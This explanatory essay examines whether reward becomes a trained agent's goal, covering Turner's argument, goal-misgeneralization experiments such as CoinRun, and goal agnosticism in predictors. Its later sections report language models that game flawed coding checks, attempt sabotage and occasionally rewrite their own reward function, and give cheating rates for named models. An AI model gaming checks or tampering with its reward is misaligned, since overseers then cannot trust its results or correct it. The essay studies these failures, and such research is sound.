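The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two levers. Suppose it pulls the left lever with probability 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), and only that lever gives a reward, of 1. If θ starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the first pull of the left lever raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. Once the probability has reached 0.99, someone moves the reward to the right lever. If training has stopped, the agent keeps pulling left. If training continues, the agent learns only when it pulls right,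 about once in 100 tries, because pulling left now gives a reward of 0 and leaves θ unchanged.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In the essay's main example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour. If it presses the button itself, it will become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear rubbish, so a robot that aims at clean rooms has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner expects some agents to develop an interest in reward, but not as their main aim.

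Q-learning's convergence guarantee seems to contradict this, but it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Under that condition, if one cell of the nine-cell grid had a button that gave a reward of 2 per step, a Q-learning agent with a table would eventually settle there, wherever it started. Turner points out that a robot that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself, which is a good reason not to apply the theorem to such a robot. A capable agent might still find the button by reasoning instead of by trial and error.

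### Selection, memory and planning

Training favours agents that earn more reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not seek reward itself, because training equally favours agents that seek anything that goes along with it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a target that is always the only red object, seeking red objects earns it as much reward as seeking reward would. Evolution likewise favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

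The reply is weaker when an agent learns many tasks. Turner acknowledges that if the same agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen an interest in reward, while each separate skill would be strengthened by only one of them.

A participant in the 2024 discussion raised a different objection, that a model-free method can produce a policy that responds to reward. Suppose the agent with the levers remembers its past choices and rewards, and the rewarded lever often changes during training. After a change, the trained agent might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch to the other, even though its parameters stay fixed. If an extra input indicates which lever is rewarded, the agent can learn to switch without first pulling the wrong one.

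This disproves the claim that such methods can only produce fixed habits. It doesn't show that the agent is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is both the task and the way to get the reward. A test of that would have to let the agent raise the number in its reward input without pulling the lever.

Turner's argument is least convincing for agents that plan. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches ahead for moves it predicts will lead to a win, which earns a reward of 1. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, and the system returns the one a learned reward model scores highest. Both systems use reward, or a prediction of it, to choose what to do, and they fall outside the stated scope of Turner's essay.

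A planner with a learned reward model pursues the reward its model predicts, which may differ from the actual reward. If all the chargers on the grid have been in the right-hand column, the model may have learned to predict reward for the column itself. After someone moves the chargers, the agent will plan an optimal route to an empty cell there. More searching can make this worse, because it favors plans whose reward the model overestimates.

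People also plan, but most say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a simulated life of perfect happiness. Another participant in the discussion argued that people do seek reward but are bad at it. On this view, they might refuse because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they would gain. The participant admitted not knowing how to test this.

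Part of the disagreement is about words. One reader of Turner's essay suggested that reward is the target of the training process but not necessarily of the trained policy. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) similarly distinguishes target states from success metrics. An agent that stops learning once deployed only acts from then on, whereas people learn and act at the same time.

### The coin at the end of the level

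The agent that ran past its coin, mentioned in the first section, was playing CoinRun, a video game with monsters and obstacles to avoid. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and reaching it gave the only reward, which was 10. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

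An agent with this failure can still collect many coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a more direct check. Making the coin invisible hardly changed how much reward the agent earned, so it must have been running into coins by accident.

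Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The *CoinRun* researchers report that another agent learned the correct goal when it continued learning on levels with misplaced coins, even though it received no rewards there.

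Agents failed in similar ways on other tasks. The first three rows of the table come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and the last from *Goal Misgeneralization*.

| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze | cheese in the top-right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Find a yellow line in a maze | yellow line | red line and yellow gem | chose the gem 89% of the time |
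| Open chests with keys | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected every key before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples, with shields against monsters | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps | kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |

Agents in the maze with cheese were harder to correct than those in CoinRun. Even when the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, they relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. The agents with shields needed only longer episodes. Those trained on 100-step episodes saw what happened after the monsters had gone, and did as well as those trained on 200-step episodes.

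The CoinRun agents also show that an agent's value function may not reveal its goal. They were trained with PPO, which uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. The value estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent that followed its value estimates would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on to the right. In the same training run, the value network had therefore learned to value the wall in place of the coin, while the action network had learned to move right.

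An agent that earns little reward in a new situation may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be pursuing a goal at all. To tell these apart, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path: either it was heading for a particular cell, or it was reacting in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. On a 20 × 20 grid, paths to a target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the paths of an agent that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the world gets larger.

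Most of these experiments were designed to produce the failure, so they don't show how common it is. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges this and calls for systematic measurements.

### Why one reward fits several goals

In the earlier robot example, chargers filled the right-hand column throughout training. If the robot earns 1 for each step at a charger, a policy of going right and a policy of going to the chargers both earn 9 when it starts in the middle column. The two policies score the same in every training run, so no amount of further training can favour one over the other.

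If the chargers are in the left-hand column in a fraction q of runs, going right earns 9(1 − q) on average, while going to the chargers still earns 9. When q is 2%, the difference is 0.18. This difference can push training toward the intended goal, though a particular learner may still not find it.

When the rewards are consistent with more than one goal, which one an agent learns depends on the agent itself. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that agents tend to learn goals that depend on simple features or that give more frequent feedback, such as collecting keys, which happens more often than opening chests.

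The designer can remove an ambiguity only by thinking of something to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic. It may have learned that she likes restaurants or that she likes to choose where to meet, and no booking from before the pandemic would show which.

Varied training may not remove one ambiguity. Moving the chargers distinguishes "go right" from "go to the chargers", but "go to the chargers" and "get reward" both fit all the new data. These two goals lead to different behavior only if the agent can get reward without doing the task. If that happens during training, the agent gets more reward by taking it directly than by doing the task.

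### What a goal input changes

A goal-conditioned agent that trains on all nine targets of the grid can't succeed by always going to the same place, so it has to use its goal input. But it also has to learn what the input means, and the training data may fit more than one meaning.

Suppose the input gives the target's row and column, and all the training targets are in the right-hand column. The agent can ignore the column number and still earn full reward. If a user then asks for the top-left corner, it may go to the top-right one. Training on all nine cells fixes this, and hindsight replay helps by treating every place the agent visits as a possible goal. But if the input is a picture, the agent may still match the colour when the user meant the shape, like the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

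*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that misread a cue of this kind. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and during training another player often showed it the right order. The agent learned to follow that player. When the researchers swapped in a player that used a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

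This agent could see its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. But unlike the agent with the levers, it hadn't learned to change course when the rewards were bad, because the other player always knew the right order in training. Giving a network its rewards as input is therefore not enough to make it pursue them.

In a forward-backward agent, a formula turns the user's reward into the input z, so the agent doesn't have to infer what a cue means. But the ambiguity can return if the learned features are too coarse to distinguish two rewards.

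### Language models and flawed rewards

For a language model, the goal input is usually an instruction in ordinary language. Developers train models on coding and other tasks, using automatic checks to supply the reward. The checks are often imperfect, so a model can sometimes pass them without following the instruction.

The instructions a model sees in training can matter as much as the reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks whose checks had known flaws. The models learned to exploit the flaws and then behaved badly in unrelated tests, including by attempting sabotage. When the training instructions said that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, the models still exploited them, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared.

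In both cases, the models earned the same reward by cheating in the same way. A likely explanation is that they learned to break rules in one case and to act on permission in the other. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), which Turner co-wrote, found that training can increase cheating even when cheating isn't rewarded. The researchers had a model solve coding problems under instructions that encouraged it to cheat. They kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them with those instructions removed. The model then cheated more often than it had before training. The honest solutions apparently still contained reasoning that focused on passing the tests. The model was trained on examples, not through reinforcement learning, but the result shows that correct labels don't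 guarantee that a model learns what was intended.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The lowest rates suggest that training with rewards doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

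These rates don't show why the models cheat. A model may pursue a high score for its own sake, or it may have learned shortcuts that used to work. Researchers call both "reward hacking", but only the first would make the model a reward optimiser. Tampering with the reward itself would be a clearer sign of that. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), models trained on a series of easily gamed tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward function, though nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

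Turner's 2022 essay left open how its argument would apply to language models. A robot that learns from scratch starts with no concept of reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model's training text already includes discussions of reinforcement learning, so further training could strengthen its reasoning about reward whenever that reasoning leads to a high score. Partly for this reason, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

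### Predictors without a default goal

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023) argues that such a predictor can be "goal agnostic", meaning that it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and that the chance of it behaving like a dangerous agent by default is negligible. The term doesn't mean that a user can give the system any goal, as with a goal-conditioned agent.

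The argument relies on the variety of the training data. Suppose a network learns to predict moves in both chess and antichess, a game in which players try to lose all their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions in ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training corrects them, so the network has to make each preference depend on the game. With millions of writers and subjects in the data, hardly any preference could improve predictions everywhere.

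The way training scores predictions also matters. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be A or B. Under the standard logarithmic penalty, giving each a probability of 0.5 results in an average penalty of 0.69, while giving A a probability of 0.9 raises it to 1.20. The training text is already written, so favouring A can't make later words easier to predict. If the network instead wrote the text itself and was rewarded for correct predictions over the whole passage, it could increase its reward by steering towards predictable text. According to the FAQ, prediction should therefore leave less room for unintended goals than training on a distant reward.

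A goal-agnostic predictor can still imitate an agent with goals. In the discussion of the FAQ, its author compares the predictor to a thermostat, which has no preferred temperature until someone sets it to 72 degrees. Once given instructions, the combined system may be as dangerous as any other agent. The FAQ responds that users can draw on the predictor's broad knowledge of what people mean, so they don't have to write a complete objective for a powerful optimiser.

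One reader argued that people would be too tempted to turn such a system into an agent if doing so were easy and brought great power. Another worried that a system with no preferences about the world might accidentally cause a disaster, because it would have no reason of its own to check the consequences of its actions. The FAQ's author agreed with much of this and considered misuse the largest remaining danger.

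The argument also depends on how developers train the predictor after it has learned from text. The FAQ suggested that fine-tuning had moved GPT-4 only slightly away from goal agnosticism, but warned that heavy training on distant, infrequent rewards could produce unpredictable goals. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning on long tasks, so the case for goal agnosticism is stronger for the original predictor than for the agent they make from it.
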